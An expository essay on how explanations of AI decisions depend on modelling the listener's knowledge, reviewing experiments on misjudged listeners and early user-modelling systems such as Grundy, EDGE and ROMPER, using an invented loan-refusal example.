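# Explaining AI Decisions to People Whose Beliefs the System Cannot See

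## What does a system need to know about a listener to explain a decision?

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Someone might ask why a bank's software turned down a loan, why a program gave a photograph a certain label, or why a planner sent a robot down one corridor and not another. Researchers worked on such questions in the 1980s, when they built expert systems from hand-written rules, and returned to them once machine learning produced systems whose workings nobody could simply read. Much of the work looks for the inputs or rules that led to the output. But an explanation helps only if it supplies what the person doesn't know or corrects what she has wrong, and a system cannot directly observe her beliefs to find out which she needs.

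Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications to find out how people explain things to each other. He uses *decision* for any output of an AI system, whether a category or a choice of action. The *explainer* is the system or person that gives the explanation. The *listener*, usually called the "explainee" in the technical literature, is the person who receives it. *Explanation* can mean the search for causes, the resulting statement, or the process of giving the listener enough knowledge to understand why the system made the decision. Justification differs from explanation because it argues that a decision is good and may leave out how the system reached it.

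An explanation of a decision has to cite a cause. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with an old example from philosophy. Learning that a man takes birth control pills might make it less surprising that he has not become pregnant to someone who knows very little biology. But the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because they played no part in the outcome.

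Whether a plausible cause explains something also depends on what the listener already knows. In another of their examples, Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan, and when her friend Bob asks why, she says she was in Rome. Suppose Bob knows that a tan can come from being in Rome while the sun shines there, from some other cause such as a tanning salon, or from both. Five combinations of Rome, sun and salon fit the tan. Rome is a cause in only two of them, and the sun shone in both, so Alice's answer also tells Bob about the weather, which she never mentioned. If Bob already knows that it rained in Rome all week, Rome isn't a cause of the tan in any combination he considers possible, and the same answer leaves him as puzzled as before. The answer may also fail as an explanation if he already knew she had been in Rome.

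A lender's letter explaining a decision to a refused applicant succeeds only if the explanation works for her. Some philosophers would call the listener a side issue, and that may be right for a theory of scientific explanation. Michael Strevens, whom Harding and colleagues quote as a spokesman for this view, compares the study of how scientists communicate explanations to an astronomer's study of atmospheric distortion, which helps in seeing the stars but is not the main subject.

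### How people choose what to say

Hardly anyone wants to hear every cause of an event. Miller cites a diagram by the psychologist Denis Hilton of the causal chain behind a fatal car accident, in a story only a few paragraphs long. The diagram contains over 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant, but people who explain the accident mention only a few. They don't choose causes by certainty alone. "Faulty seals" seems a better explanation of why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 than "there was oxygen in the atmosphere", even though Miller counts the oxygen as known and the seals as merely likely. The explainer leaves out the oxygen because they assume the listener already knows it is present at every shuttle launch.

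A listener's expectations matter as much as her knowledge. Drawing on philosophy and psychology, Miller argues that "why P?" nearly always means "why P rather than Q?", where Q is what the listener expected. Philosophers call Q the *foil*, and people often leave it unsaid. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean why she did that rather than leave it closed, open the window, or let Michael open the door. "Because she was hot" answers someone who expected the door to stay closed, but not someone who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action.

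Miller's imaginary program for sorting pictures of arthropods also has to fit its explanation to what the user expected. If it labels a picture "beetle" and the user expected "spider", it can point out that the animal has six legs. Flies have six legs too, so a user who expected "fly" has to hear about the eyes instead. In Miller's simplified table, a beetle has two eyes and a fly has five.

The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber hold that not every why-question has a foil, an alternative outcome the asker has in mind. People who ask out of curiosity may want a plain causal explanation, while those who ask out of surprise want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The objection seems sound, but it matters little when people challenge a decision, because they have usually expected a different one.

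Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people adjust an explanation to what the listener knows, using a police report about George, a young man charged with assault after a school fight. Each participant explained the assault to a partner, who was actually a researcher. The experimenters told some participants that the partner already knew about George himself, others that the partner knew the circumstances of the fight, and the rest that the partner knew neither. Participants picked causes that they thought the partner had not heard, so their explanations of the same assault differed. Because they had been told what the partner knew, the result shows that people use such information when they have it, but not that they are good at working it out.

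Miller concludes that people present explanations "relative to the explainer's beliefs about the explainee's beliefs", so every explanation rests on a guess about the listener. That guess can determine whether a sentence is meant as an explanation or an argument. "The water is hot because the central heating is on" explains the hot water to someone who has felt it, but is an argument that the water must be hot when said to someone who doubts it.

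Explaining everything would spare a system from guessing what a listener needs to know, but Miller reports mixed evidence on whether it helps. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from his weekly hours of study, and found that irrelevant details about him made the predictions less extreme, whether he studied 3 hours or 31. The effect disappeared when the experimenters said that they had chosen the details at random, which suggests that people otherwise assume whatever an explainer mentions is relevant. However, Kulesza and colleagues varied the explanations that a music recommender gave, and found that accurate and complete ones left users with the best understanding of how it worked, though users also found them less worth the effort.

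In a more recent experiment, the explainer was an AI system. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had 628 people choose exercises for fictional characters. One was Natalie, 62 and retired, who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates. Some participants read all the reasons for pilates. Others read that many people would choose resistance training, and then only how the two differ: resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The prediction of what many people would choose came from a separate model, trained on earlier human choices to predict what an average person would pick.

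People improved their own decision-making more when an explanation contrasted the program's choice with the one it predicted they would make than when it only supported the program's choice. Participants learned less when the program picked the alternative at random, but the difference was only marginally significant. Using each participant's own earlier choice as the alternative produced no more learning than using a predicted one. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence for contrasting choices than for predicting the listener's choice correctly.

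### What the explainer cannot see

A *user model* is the explainer's stored estimate of what a listener knows, believes and wants. In their early 1988 survey, *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems*, Kass and Finin point out that even a compiler has a user model in a weak sense, because its designers made assumptions about the programmers who would use it. They reserve the term for information that a system stores explicitly and can reason about, and they divide that information into goals and plans, capabilities, attitudes, and knowledge or belief. A few of these matter most for explaining a decision.

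A listener may lack a fact or have a *misconception*, which is a false belief. Suppose two users of the arthropod program ask why it labelled a picture "spider". One has never learned how many legs spiders have, and the answer "because it has eight legs" tells her. The other is sure that spiders have six, so the same answer sounds to him as if the program made a mistake. He needs that belief corrected before he can accept the reason. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, describe a family of methods, called model reconciliation, that correct the listener's understanding of the problem until the decision makes sense in light of it. They add that a person can understand the problem correctly and still be unable to work out that the decision follows, because the planner computes far more than she can.

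A system also needs to know which words it can use with a listener. Doctors can say "myocardial infarction" to one another because of what Herbert Clark, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calls *common ground*, which is what both people know and know that they share. It isn't enough for each to know the same thing separately. If Ken and Maggy each expect to be at the British Museum at noon, they don't have an appointment until each can also count on the other expecting to be there. Similarly, an explainer can't safely use a technical term just because the listener knows it. The explainer needs some reason to think she does, such as her profession or something she said earlier. Listeners have the same problem with chatbots, which belong to no profession. Clark observes that a nuclear physicist will wonder whether she can talk to one about leptons as she would to a colleague.

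The system also cannot see the listener's goals. Kass and Finin retell an exchange at a station information booth, where a traveller asks only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" and the attendant replies "Gate 10." The attendant assumed that anyone who names a train wants to board it or meet it, and supplied the information the traveller would need to do either. Somebody who asks about a refused loan may want to contest the refusal or to know what to change before applying again, and each purpose needs a different answer. The difference is even greater with a planning system, because a developer looking for a bug may want the steps of the search, which would be of little use to the person whose day the plan rearranges.

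Finally, the system may not know the foil, which is the alternative the listener has in mind, and the foil can be stranger than the system's designers expect. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) gives the example of an image recogniser that labels a picture "indigo bunting", a blue songbird. Pointing to the colour answers a user who had a chickadee in mind, but a user who wonders why the program didn't see denim trousers needs to hear about the wings and beak.

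### One listener or many

In conversation, people correct bad guesses as they go. Clark quotes a man who asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "Have a car?", he says "Yeah", and she then answers "No". A newspaper reporter can't do this, and has to imagine a class of readers and write for what they probably know. A chemistry professor with some well-prepared students and others who are lost must decide which of them to teach to.

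The woman with no car and the students in the lecture hall pose different problems. With a single unknown listener, the explainer doesn't know what she believes but might find out by asking, and the explanation only has to make sense to her. Many readers of one text will hold different beliefs. Even an author who knew what each of them believed could not write one short text that suited everybody, but might decide to write two.

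### An invented loan refusal

In an invented example simple enough to calculate with, a lender refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income (fact R). One applicant's own debts come to 31% of her income, but she has also co-signed someone else's loan. The lender counts that loan in full, which brings her total to 46% (fact F). The lender's system refuses her, and she asks why.

She understands the refusal only if she holds both facts. With R alone, she compares 31% with 40% and concludes that the lender has made a mistake. With F alone, she knows that her debts count as 46% of her income but has no idea that this is too much. From whatever the system has on record about her, it arrives at this estimate:

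| What the applicant knows | Probability | What she still needs to hear |
|---|---|---|
| R but not F | 0.5 | The co-signed loan counts in full and brings her debts to 46% of income |
| F but not R | 0.3 | The lender refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income |
| Neither | 0.2 | Both of these |

The probabilities add up to 1, so the system has ruled out an applicant who knows both facts, since she would have nothing left to ask. The other applicants would all type the same question but need different explanations. If the system recites the 40% rule to an applicant who already knows it, she learns nothing and still thinks her debts are at 31%.

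For simplicity, the example assumes that the applicant understands the words, wants to know the actual reason, and draws the conclusion once she has both facts. It also assumes that she only lacks information, whereas a real applicant who had added up her debts and was certain of the 31% would have a misconception. The numbers describe uncertainty about one woman. If the lender instead sent one standard letter to a thousand refused applicants in the same proportions, 500 of them would know only the rule, 300 would know only how their debts add up, and 200 would know neither.

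A system that cannot see the applicant's beliefs has four options. It can infer them from what she says and does. It can hedge by choosing an explanation that works for more than one set of beliefs she might hold. It can ask her what she believes before explaining. Or it can do without a user model, which avoids the harm a wrong one may cause.

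## What happens when an explainer pictures the wrong listener?

An explainer who overestimates what a listener knows skips steps she needs, while one who underestimates it spends time on things she already knows. Many people consider underestimation the safer mistake, and software designers have a slogan for it, "keep it simple, stupid". Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2007), in *Is underestimation less detrimental than overestimation?*, tested that advice by giving experts false information about the people they were helping.

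### An experiment with planted errors

The researchers paired 45 advanced computer science students, the experts, with 45 psychology and humanities students, the laypeople. Each pair exchanged typed messages from separate rooms. The layperson sent the expert six prepared questions, such as what an FTP server is and why a printer prints only one frame of a web page, and could then ask as many more as they liked. Beforehand, the laypeople averaged about 1 point out of 18 on the six questions. They did know something about computers, because the researchers admitted only people who got 5 to 8 items right on each of two 12-item tests. This left room to rate them too high or too low.

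Throughout the conversation, the expert's screen showed ratings of the layperson's knowledge of computers and the internet on six-point scales. Fifteen experts saw the true ratings, 15 saw ratings two points too high, and 15 saw ratings two points too low.

Experts who saw an inflated rating wrote more sentences like "FTP is a TCP/IP-based protocol for transferring files between remote computer systems", which only someone with a background in computing would understand. Those who saw a deflated rating wrote more like "HTML is a language in which web pages are written". Answers were a little over 110 words long in all three groups, so the experts who kept it simple included more basic material rather than writing less.

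| Average per pair | True level shown | Level too high | Level too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical terms in the expert's answers | 15.6 | 19.9 | 11.1 |
| Layperson's gain on the 18-point test | 8.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Questions about something the expert had written | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Questions asking for further information | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Laypeople learned about a quarter less when their expert had false information about what they knew. That difference is statistically significant when both misinformed groups together are compared with the accurately informed one, but the averages and spreads that Wittwer and colleagues published imply that neither misinformed group would differ significantly on its own. The same figures are consistent with one error being worse than the other by about two points, so the experiment can't establish the researchers' conclusion that the two do equal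 harm. It also gives no support to the idea that underestimating people is safe, so an explainer who is unsure about a listener can't assume that the simplest explanation will do no harm.

Laypeople's follow-up questions reflected how the expert had misjudged them. Those whose expert had overrated them asked what his words meant, for instance what it means to execute a command line in UNIX. Those whose expert had underrated them understood him well enough but tended to ask for information he had left out, although this second pattern fell just short of significance. Asking questions didn't make up for the loss in either group. Laypeople asked fewer than four questions on average over six topics, and the experts' last explanations were as technical, or as basic, as their first. The experts seem not to have concluded from questions like the one about UNIX that the layperson probably knew less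 than they had assumed.

They may have been unusually slow to do so because the researchers had told them that the layperson's level came from a test, and the rating stayed on the screen. People might give up an impression they had formed themselves more easily. A system that stores a user model and never revises it is closer to the experiment's conditions, and a language model may go wrong even without a false profile, since it can invent details about a user. The result also applies only to listeners who already know something. The simplest explanation may well be best for a true beginner, but an explainer who is unsure of the listener's level doesn't know whether he is talking to one.

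### Is a wrong picture worse than none?

*Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson's Knowledge* (Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl, 2004) reports an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 60 pairs of experts and laypeople. The laypeople's knowledge varied widely. Some experts saw an accurate profile of the layperson, some saw one drawn at random from earlier participants' results, and some saw no profile at all.

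To find out why such a profile helps, the researchers also tested a random one, which would still remind the expert that he was addressing a layperson. The random profile didn't help, so the benefit doesn't come simply from that reminder. On answers marked from 0 to 3, laypeople improved by 1.52 points when the expert had an accurate profile, 0.99 when he had none and 0.80 when he had a random one. They also asked about half as many questions when the profile was accurate (2.2, against 4.4 with no profile and 4.7 with a random one).

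Accurate information about the particular person clearly helped. It is less certain that false information was worse than no information. The gap between those two conditions, 0.99 versus 0.80, is small compared with the variation among individuals, and the researchers tested for a trend across all three conditions instead of comparing the two directly. A random profile will also be roughly right for some people by chance, so it understates the harm a consistently wrong one could do. The experiment gives designers only a weak reason to prefer no user model to an unreliable one.

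Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl (2006), in *How to Make Instructional Explanations in Human Tutoring More Effective*, applied the same idea to teaching. In 30 pairs, advanced psychology students explained depression and phobias to first-year students, and half of these tutors could see what their student already knew. Both groups of students improved equally on a multiple-choice test of the concepts, so that test alone would have shown no benefit from knowing the listener. But when the students had to explain new cases, such as how a woman came to be afraid of flying, those whose tutors had the information applied the theories better and made fewer false statements about them.

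The researchers counted false beliefs only after the tutoring, so they can't tell misconceptions that tutors corrected from ones that their explanations avoided creating.

### Why experts misjudge what others know

In these experiments, a test supplied the accurate information about the listener. Without one, explainers often misjudge what their listeners know. Nückles and colleagues cite a study in which Chi, Siler and Jeong asked tutors to assess what their students understood. The tutors overestimated how much the students had right and underestimated how much they had wrong. A tutor who underestimates a student's mistakes will leave misconceptions uncorrected because he doesn't know they are there.

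Experts also find it hard to remember what it is like not to know something. The organisational researcher Pamela Hinds asked experts to predict how long novices would take to do an unfamiliar, complex task, and their estimates were much too short. She called this the *curse of expertise*. But according to Wittwer and colleagues, Bromme and others found that computer experts underestimated how familiar laypeople were with common computer terms, apparently because the experts thought of their own knowledge as exclusive. A rule such as "assume they know less than you think" would therefore correct some mistakes and make others worse.

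Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, found that people overestimated others' knowledge more as they learned the answers themselves. In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what percentage of other students would know each one without having studied it. They went through the questions three times. Their own score rose from 43% to 88%, and their estimates for other students rose from 53% to 57%, though the true figure was 44%. They also became slightly worse at judging which questions others would find hard, as the correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

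The explanation for these small changes is that someone who struggles with a question has a clue that others will struggle too, and she loses that clue once she learns the answer. Tullis and Feder got participants to rely less on their own knowledge, but this didn't improve their estimates. In earlier research that they review, warning people about the bias and rewarding them for avoiding it didn't remove it either. Similarly, in the experiment with random profiles, prompting experts to think about the layperson didn't help without true information about her. The staff who write a lender's refusal letters may have the same difficulty. They have known the 40% rule for years, and trying harder to imagine an applicant who has never heard of it may not tell them how many such applicants there are.

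### When help for beginners gets in the way

Educational psychologists call it the *expertise reversal effect* when help that benefits beginners hinders people who know more. Wittwer and colleagues review research on textbooks that provides some of the evidence. Britton and Gülgöz found that readers understood a text much better once it included background information that the original had left unstated. But McNamara and colleagues found that students who already knew a fair amount about a subject learned more from a harder-to-follow version of a text. In a study by Wolfe and colleagues, people learned little from texts about the heart if they knew too little to connect with them or already knew most of the contents.

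There are at least two possible explanations for why a knowledgeable reader might learn less from an easy text. She may read it without thinking, or she may have to spend effort matching familiar explanations to what she already knows. Neither is needed to explain the planted-error experiment, where the laypeople whose knowledge was underestimated may have learned less simply because they received less of the information being tested. The experts had replaced advanced statements with basic ones, and these laypeople's questions tended to be requests for what was missing.

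If so, the problem lies in replacing detail, and adding a simple explanation alongside the detail could be harmless. Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026), in *I don't know anything about laptops!*, tested something close to this with Cleo, a scripted chatbot that advises people on buying a laptop. They recruited 251 people, about half of whom rated themselves as knowing a lot about laptops, and randomly assigned each to one of four versions. The first gave only specifications, such as 8–16 GB of RAM. The second added a label like "entry-level to mid-range", the third instead added a sentence on what RAM does, and the fourth added both. No version adjusted its wording to what each user knew.

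Novices benefited from the explanations. On a five-point scale for how much they had learned, they averaged 2.9 with bare specifications and 4.0 with everything. The labels alone didn't help them, since calling a processor "mid-range" doesn't tell a novice what a processor does.

The knowledgeable users' ratings didn't differ significantly between versions, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the bare one, in line with expertise reversal. When asked whether Cleo had given them the right amount of information, they averaged 3.3 with bare specifications and 4.0 with everything, so if anything they leaned towards more. Schott and colleagues recommend showing everybody the full version. That seems reasonable for one-sentence explanations, but knowledgeable users might have reacted differently to ten sentences of background on each component. There were also only 30 to 35 knowledgeable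 users per version, and the researchers didn't test what anyone had understood.

### Mismatches in real conversations with an assistant

Cleo followed a script, but a general-purpose assistant sets its level anew in each conversation. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) looked for mismatches in 25,033 conversations between people and Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, rated each user's expertise on five levels from novice to expert, using only the user's messages. Then, using only Copilot's replies, it rated how expert the replies were and how expert a user they seemed to be written for.

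By this measure, Copilot overestimated users in 57% of conversations and underestimated them in 4%. Satisfaction, which another automated method estimated from the text, was lower when Copilot underestimated the user. The pattern appeared in complex tasks, such as analysing or creating something (a correlation of −0.15), but not in simple ones (0.02). Even if these measurements are accurate, the relationship is weak, since the mismatch accounted for about 3% of the variation in satisfaction.

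It is also unclear whether the mismatch caused the dissatisfaction. A bad answer to a difficult question may look inexpert but annoy the user because it is bad. Palta and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational. The 57% is also doubtful, because the model rated nearly two thirds of users as novices, and some may have been more expert than they looked. A two-line question often shows little about what its author knows. Assistants have also changed a great deal since mid-2024.

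Copilot users seemed happiest with expert replies whatever their own level, while laypeople in the planted-error experiment learned less from experts who overrated them. Both findings can be true because satisfaction is different from learning. A user may be pleased with an impressive answer that she only half understands, and people sometimes accept explanations that mislead them. We can't tell from the Copilot data how often that happened, because nobody tested what the users had learned.

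### Four kinds of damage

The lender's system can fail to explain its decision to the refused loan applicant by overestimating or underestimating what she knows. Suppose it assumes that she knows the 40% rule and tells her only about the co-signed loan. If the rule was the one fact she lacked, she still has no explanation. If the system instead assumes she knows too little, basic material can crowd out the fact she needs.

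A misconception is harder to deal with than a missing fact, because an explainer can guard against missing facts by adding a sentence or two, but there is no short list of all the false beliefs an applicant might hold. Suppose the applicant is certain a loan she co-signed for her brother isn't her debt. If the letter gives only the 46% figure, she will think somebody has made an arithmetic mistake, so it also has to say that the lender counts the co-signed loan in full. In *Diagnosis and repair?*, Jucks, Brummernhenrich and colleagues cite research in which tutors and online advisers generally failed to notice where a layperson's understanding was wrong. When they did notice, they often just stated the correct information without explaining what was wrong with the layperson's view. The planted-error experiment can't show how much harm this does, since its markers scored both wrong and missing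 answers as zero.

Telling people what they already know usually does less harm. An applicant who knows the 40% rule loses a few seconds reading it again, and Cleo's knowledgeable users didn't seem to mind a sentence about RAM. The harm grows with the length of the explanation, especially if the fact the applicant needs is on the second page.

The evidence is thinnest on whether people take offence at being talked down to. Lower satisfaction among underestimated Copilot users could reflect offence, or irritation at answers that lacked detail. Cleo's knowledgeable users didn't trust it less when it explained basic terms. Neither study asked people whether they felt patronised, and a refused applicant might be touchier about it than someone shopping for a laptop.

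### From teaching to decisions

Most of the controlled experiments measured how much people learned, but an applicant who asks about a refusal isn't trying to learn a subject. If easy texts teach knowledgeable readers less because they don't have to think, that hardly matters to a lender, who should be glad if the applicant understands the letter without effort. The findings about the harm from leaving out information apply much better to refusal letters.

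General expertise is also a poorer guide to what an applicant needs. Someone's score on a computer test helps predict whether he will understand "TCP/IP". But a retired banker may be just as unaware as a student that this particular lender counts a co-signed loan in full. Rating the applicant as an expert helps the system choose its words, but does very little to identify which facts she is missing about her own case.

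A wrong picture of the listener could do more damage when explaining a loan refusal than in teaching. The laypeople with misinformed experts still gained about three quarters as much as the others, because people can learn something from an incomplete account of FTP. An incomplete explanation of a refusal may only make the applicant surer that the lender has made a mistake. She also has fewer chances to clear up a misunderstanding, because she may have only a letter, whereas the laypeople had about an hour and a half with a person whose only job was to answer them.

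Finally, a student has little reason to suspect a tutor of lying about phobias, but a refused loan applicant may well suspect the lender. The lender may also care more about getting her to go away than about helping her understand. Knowing exactly what she believes would help an honest lender explain the refusal, but it would also help a dishonest one find a story she will accept.

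## How did early dialogue systems represent what a user believes?

From the late 1970s, researchers tried several ways of storing a system's guesses about what a user knows, in programs that recommended novels, answered questions about computers and explained how devices work. Later systems still use three of them: sets of assumptions about a type of person, lists of facts marked to show which ones the user knows, and records of false beliefs. None of the three can represent everything a user might believe, so a system can misjudge a user because it cannot record what she believes.

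### Stereotypes

Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian, had to recommend novels to people it had no information about. Rich (1979) argues in *User Modeling via Stereotypes* that it couldn't simply ask them to describe themselves, because that would take too many questions and people's answers are unreliable. A student, for example, can't tell a program which of his beliefs are wrong.

A *stereotype* in this sense is a set of default assumptions about a kind of user, which the system applies until evidence overrides them. Grundy's "sports person" loves thrills (5 on a scale from −5 to 5) and can't stand romance (−5). Each assumption also has a confidence rating from 0 to 1000, which is 700 for thrills and 500 for romance. A *trigger* is an event that activates a stereotype. If a user says he doesn't watch television, Grundy classes him as a "non-TV person" with a confidence rating of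 800, and so assumes that he is probably educated and serious. Rich notes that he may just be unable to afford a television.

Grundy starts every new user with the stereotype "any person", which has middling values and confidence ratings so low that almost any other evidence replaces them. When two stereotypes disagree about a user's tastes, Grundy averages their values, weighted by confidence, and lowers its confidence rating for the result. It also records which stereotypes led to each assumption.

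In Rich's sample conversation, a user called John Greene describes himself as humorous, adventurous and Jewish, among other things. Grundy infers from "Jewish" that he is politically liberal and interested in religion, and suggests a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun. When the novel doesn't appeal to Greene, Grundy checks its reasons for suggesting it by asking him about character development, romance and politics. His answer to a fourth question shows that he has no interest in the relationship of man to God. Grundy corrects that one assumption and suggests another novel, which does appeal to him.

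Rich tested Grundy with 23 people. They said they might like 102 of its 141 suggestions (72%), but only 54 of 114 books picked at random (47%). However, Grundy used its model of the user to choose which features of a book to mention, while the random suggestions came with random features. The higher rate could therefore reflect better choices of books, more attractive descriptions, or both. The test also measured what people wanted to read, which is easier to check than what they believe.

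Grundy's stereotypes could be wrong about a user even when several of them agreed. Grundy inferred that ten people were interested in the conflict between art and science, and it was right about nine. The tenth matched three stereotypes that predict this interest (scientist, artist and contemplative) but said he definitely wasn't interested. Grundy's confidence rises when stereotypes agree, so it should have been unusually high for this wrong inference.

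Rich had almost no data to base the stereotypes on, so Grundy started with her own ideas about people and adjusted the numbers as people used it. For example, it lowered the "man" stereotype's ratings for fast, suspenseful books because the men who used the program were mostly intellectuals. But Grundy never created new stereotypes, so it could only describe someone unlike any of its 90 types as a mixture of them, until that person had rejected enough books to correct the description.

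David Chin's KNOME was part of the UNIX Consultant, a program that answered questions about the UNIX operating system. KNOME grouped users by expertise and facts about UNIX by difficulty, so the designer did not have to decide, fact by fact, what each kind of user knew. It worked out a user's level during the conversation. If someone asked a question that only an expert would ask, the system could assume that she also knew the easy commands and leave them out of its answer.

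The designer still has to grade the facts in advance, and the method assumes that people learn a subject roughly in order of difficulty. Someone who has copied one advanced command from a colleague may not know how to list her own files. If KNOME classifies her as an expert, its answer may leave out the step she needs. The method would work even less well for the refused loan applicant, since neither of her two facts is difficult.

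### Overlays

An *overlay* lists what the system knows and marks whether the user knows each item too. For the applicant, the list would contain the 40% rule (R) and the 46% total (F). An overlay that marks R as known and F as unknown describes the applicant the lender considers most likely. Unlike a stereotype, an overlay can describe any combination of known and unknown facts. It needs only one mark per fact, even though 20 facts allow more than a million combinations.

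Alison Cawsey used an overlay in EDGE, a program that explained simple electronic circuits. Carberry describes how it worked in *Explanation and Interaction*, a review of Cawsey's book of the same name. The user stated her level of expertise, and EDGE used a stereotype for that level to set the first marks, with some concepts marked as ones she might or might not know. Some of her questions and answers then changed the mark for the concept she was talking about. Others changed EDGE's estimate of her general level, and with it the marks for concepts that hadn't come up yet. Later systems replaced such marks with probabilities.

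EDGE used the overlay to skip background the user already knew and to work out what had gone wrong when she didn't understand. In an example from Cawsey and Raudaskoski's *Repair Work in Human-Computer Dialogue*, a user responds to an explanation with only "Huh?" EDGE has recorded what it assumed she knew, so it picks an assumption that may have been wrong and asks whether she knows what sort of circuit a light detector is. She doesn't, so it tells her and carries on. The misinformed computer experts in the planted-error experiment don't seem to have rechecked their assumptions in this way, although their listeners asked much clearer questions.

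In another example, EDGE asks for the light detector's output voltage, and the user answers "High". EDGE tells her she is wrong and compares the circuit with a heat detector, whose voltage depends on heat instead of light. An overlay can record that she hasn't understood the circuit, but not what she believes instead. She might believe the voltage is always high, or she might have assumed the question was about a circuit in bright light.

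An overlay also can't represent a true belief that is missing from the system's own knowledge base. Suppose the applicant's brother paid off the co-signed loan last week, but the lender's records don't show it. She correctly believes that her debts come to 31% of her income. The overlay can only mark F as unknown to her, so the system will explain F to her even though it is no longer true.

Users with uneven knowledge also cause problems for EDGE. A hobbyist may have built dozens of circuits without learning the textbook terms. If she doesn't recognise a few of those terms, EDGE may lower its estimate of her level and start explaining things she has already done. It can correct the marks one at a time as she responds, but she has to read some unnecessary explanations first.

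Cawsey had people use EDGE to get explanations of four circuits and then fill in a questionnaire. They noticed many inadequacies, which she lists in her book. According to Carberry, the main purpose was to find improvements rather than to test whether the approach was sound. The evaluation therefore doesn't establish how much the overlay helped, if at all.

Before EDGE could mark anything, someone had to write out the knowledge about circuits piece by piece. That is feasible for devices that always work the same way, but the facts behind a loan refusal differ from one applicant to the next, so a lender's system would have to write part of the list anew for each decision. *Mediators* (Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller, 2022), which sets out a plan for conversational agents that explain language-processing models, still cites EDGE for the idea of updating both a user's knowledge and her level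 of expertise during the dialogue.

### Misconceptions

To represent a user's false belief, a system needs to store a statement that it doesn't treat as true. Many early tutoring programs stored a list of the mistakes their designers expected students to make, with a written response to each. McCoy, in *Reasoning on a Highlighted User Model to Respond to Misconceptions*, objects that such a program has no way to handle a mistake that isn't on the list. Sleeman had proposed working out the faulty algebra rule behind a student's wrong answer instead. McCoy considers this a major improvement, but notes that it gives no measure of how likely a particular faulty rule is and doesn't show how to correct it.

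McCoy's own program, ROMPER, looked for the reasoning that might have led to a user's mistake. She had studied transcripts of people talking to each other, or to what they thought was an expert system. In a full correction, the speaker rejected the mistaken claim, gave the right answer, and often refuted whatever might have misled the other person. Many of the corrections followed one of a few patterns.

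She illustrates them with a user who says that whales are fish. If the user model shows that he thinks whales and fish are alike, the system concedes that both have fins and live in water, then points out that whales breathe through lungs and feed their young with milk. If he has only noticed that whales are like sharks, the system concedes that likeness instead. A user who thinks that whales have gills may be confusing whales with sharks or gills with fins, so the system asks whether he meant sharks or fins.

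The working version of ROMPER dealt with financial securities, where what a person has confused may depend on what the conversation has been about. Suppose a user asks about the penalty for cashing in a Treasury bill early. There isn't one, but money market certificates and Treasury bonds both have one, so she could be thinking of either. ROMPER guesses that she has confused the bill with whichever is more similar to it, and it measures similarity with a formula from the psychologist Amos Tversky:

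similarity = weight of the shared properties − weight of those only the first has − weight of those only the second has

The weights depend on the topic. If the conversation has been about savings, the length of the investment and the size of the denominations each get a weight of 1, and safety gets 0.5. If it has been about who issues the securities, the issuer and safety each get 1, and the place of purchase gets 0.5. With McCoy's descriptions of the three securities, and a weight of zero for every other property, the scores come out as follows:

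| Similarity to a Treasury bill | Talking about savings | Talking about issuers |
|---|---|---|
| Money market certificate | 1 | −5 |
| Treasury bond | −3.5 | 2.5 |

The certificate and the bill both run for three months and come in units of $1,000, so a saver could easily confuse them. Someone who has been asking about government securities is more likely to have the bond in mind. The system can therefore give two different answers to the same question from the same user.

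This method could work for an applicant who is certain that a loan she co-signed isn't her debt. She may think co-signing is like giving a character reference, which wouldn't add to her debts. The system could tell her that the loan does count and ask whether she was thinking of a reference. But she might instead think the loan doesn't count because her brother promised to make all the payments, which isn't a confusion between similar things. When a mistake fits none of ROMPER's patterns, the system only says that the belief is wrong and states the correct answer. It would tell her that the loan counts, but not why her brother's promise makes no difference.

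ROMPER can also find a pattern that isn't the real reason for a user's mistake. A similarity in the user model could explain the mistake, but the user may have made it some other way. The transcripts show what human advisers say, which is good evidence that ROMPER's responses sound natural, but they don't show how often it finds the wrong reason or whether addressing the supposed reason changes people's minds.

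A more serious problem is that ROMPER treats every disagreement as the user's mistake. McCoy's *The ROMPER System* assumes that the system is an expert in its subject, so the user model may contradict the system's knowledge but never add to it. Suppose the lender's records are out of date and the applicant correctly believes that her brother has repaid the loan. Unlike an overlay, ROMPER can record that she disagrees with it, but it will still conclude that she is wrong and politely correct her.

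### Parts and processes

Earlier programs that adapted to a user's knowledge had changed only how much detail they gave. In *Description Strategies for Naive and Expert Users*, Cécile Paris compared encyclopedias for adults and for children and found that they used different strategies to describe complex objects. The adult texts mostly listed parts, while the children's texts described how the objects worked. For example, an adult encyclopedia might name a microphone's diaphragm, coil and magnet, while a children's encyclopedia might explain that sound makes the diaphragm vibrate, which moves the coil near the magnet and produces an electric current.

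Paris built both strategies into a program called TAILOR, which described the parts to experts and the process to novices. A list of parts may be enough for an expert, who can work out how they fit together. A novice can't work that out, and a longer list would only give her more parts she doesn't understand.

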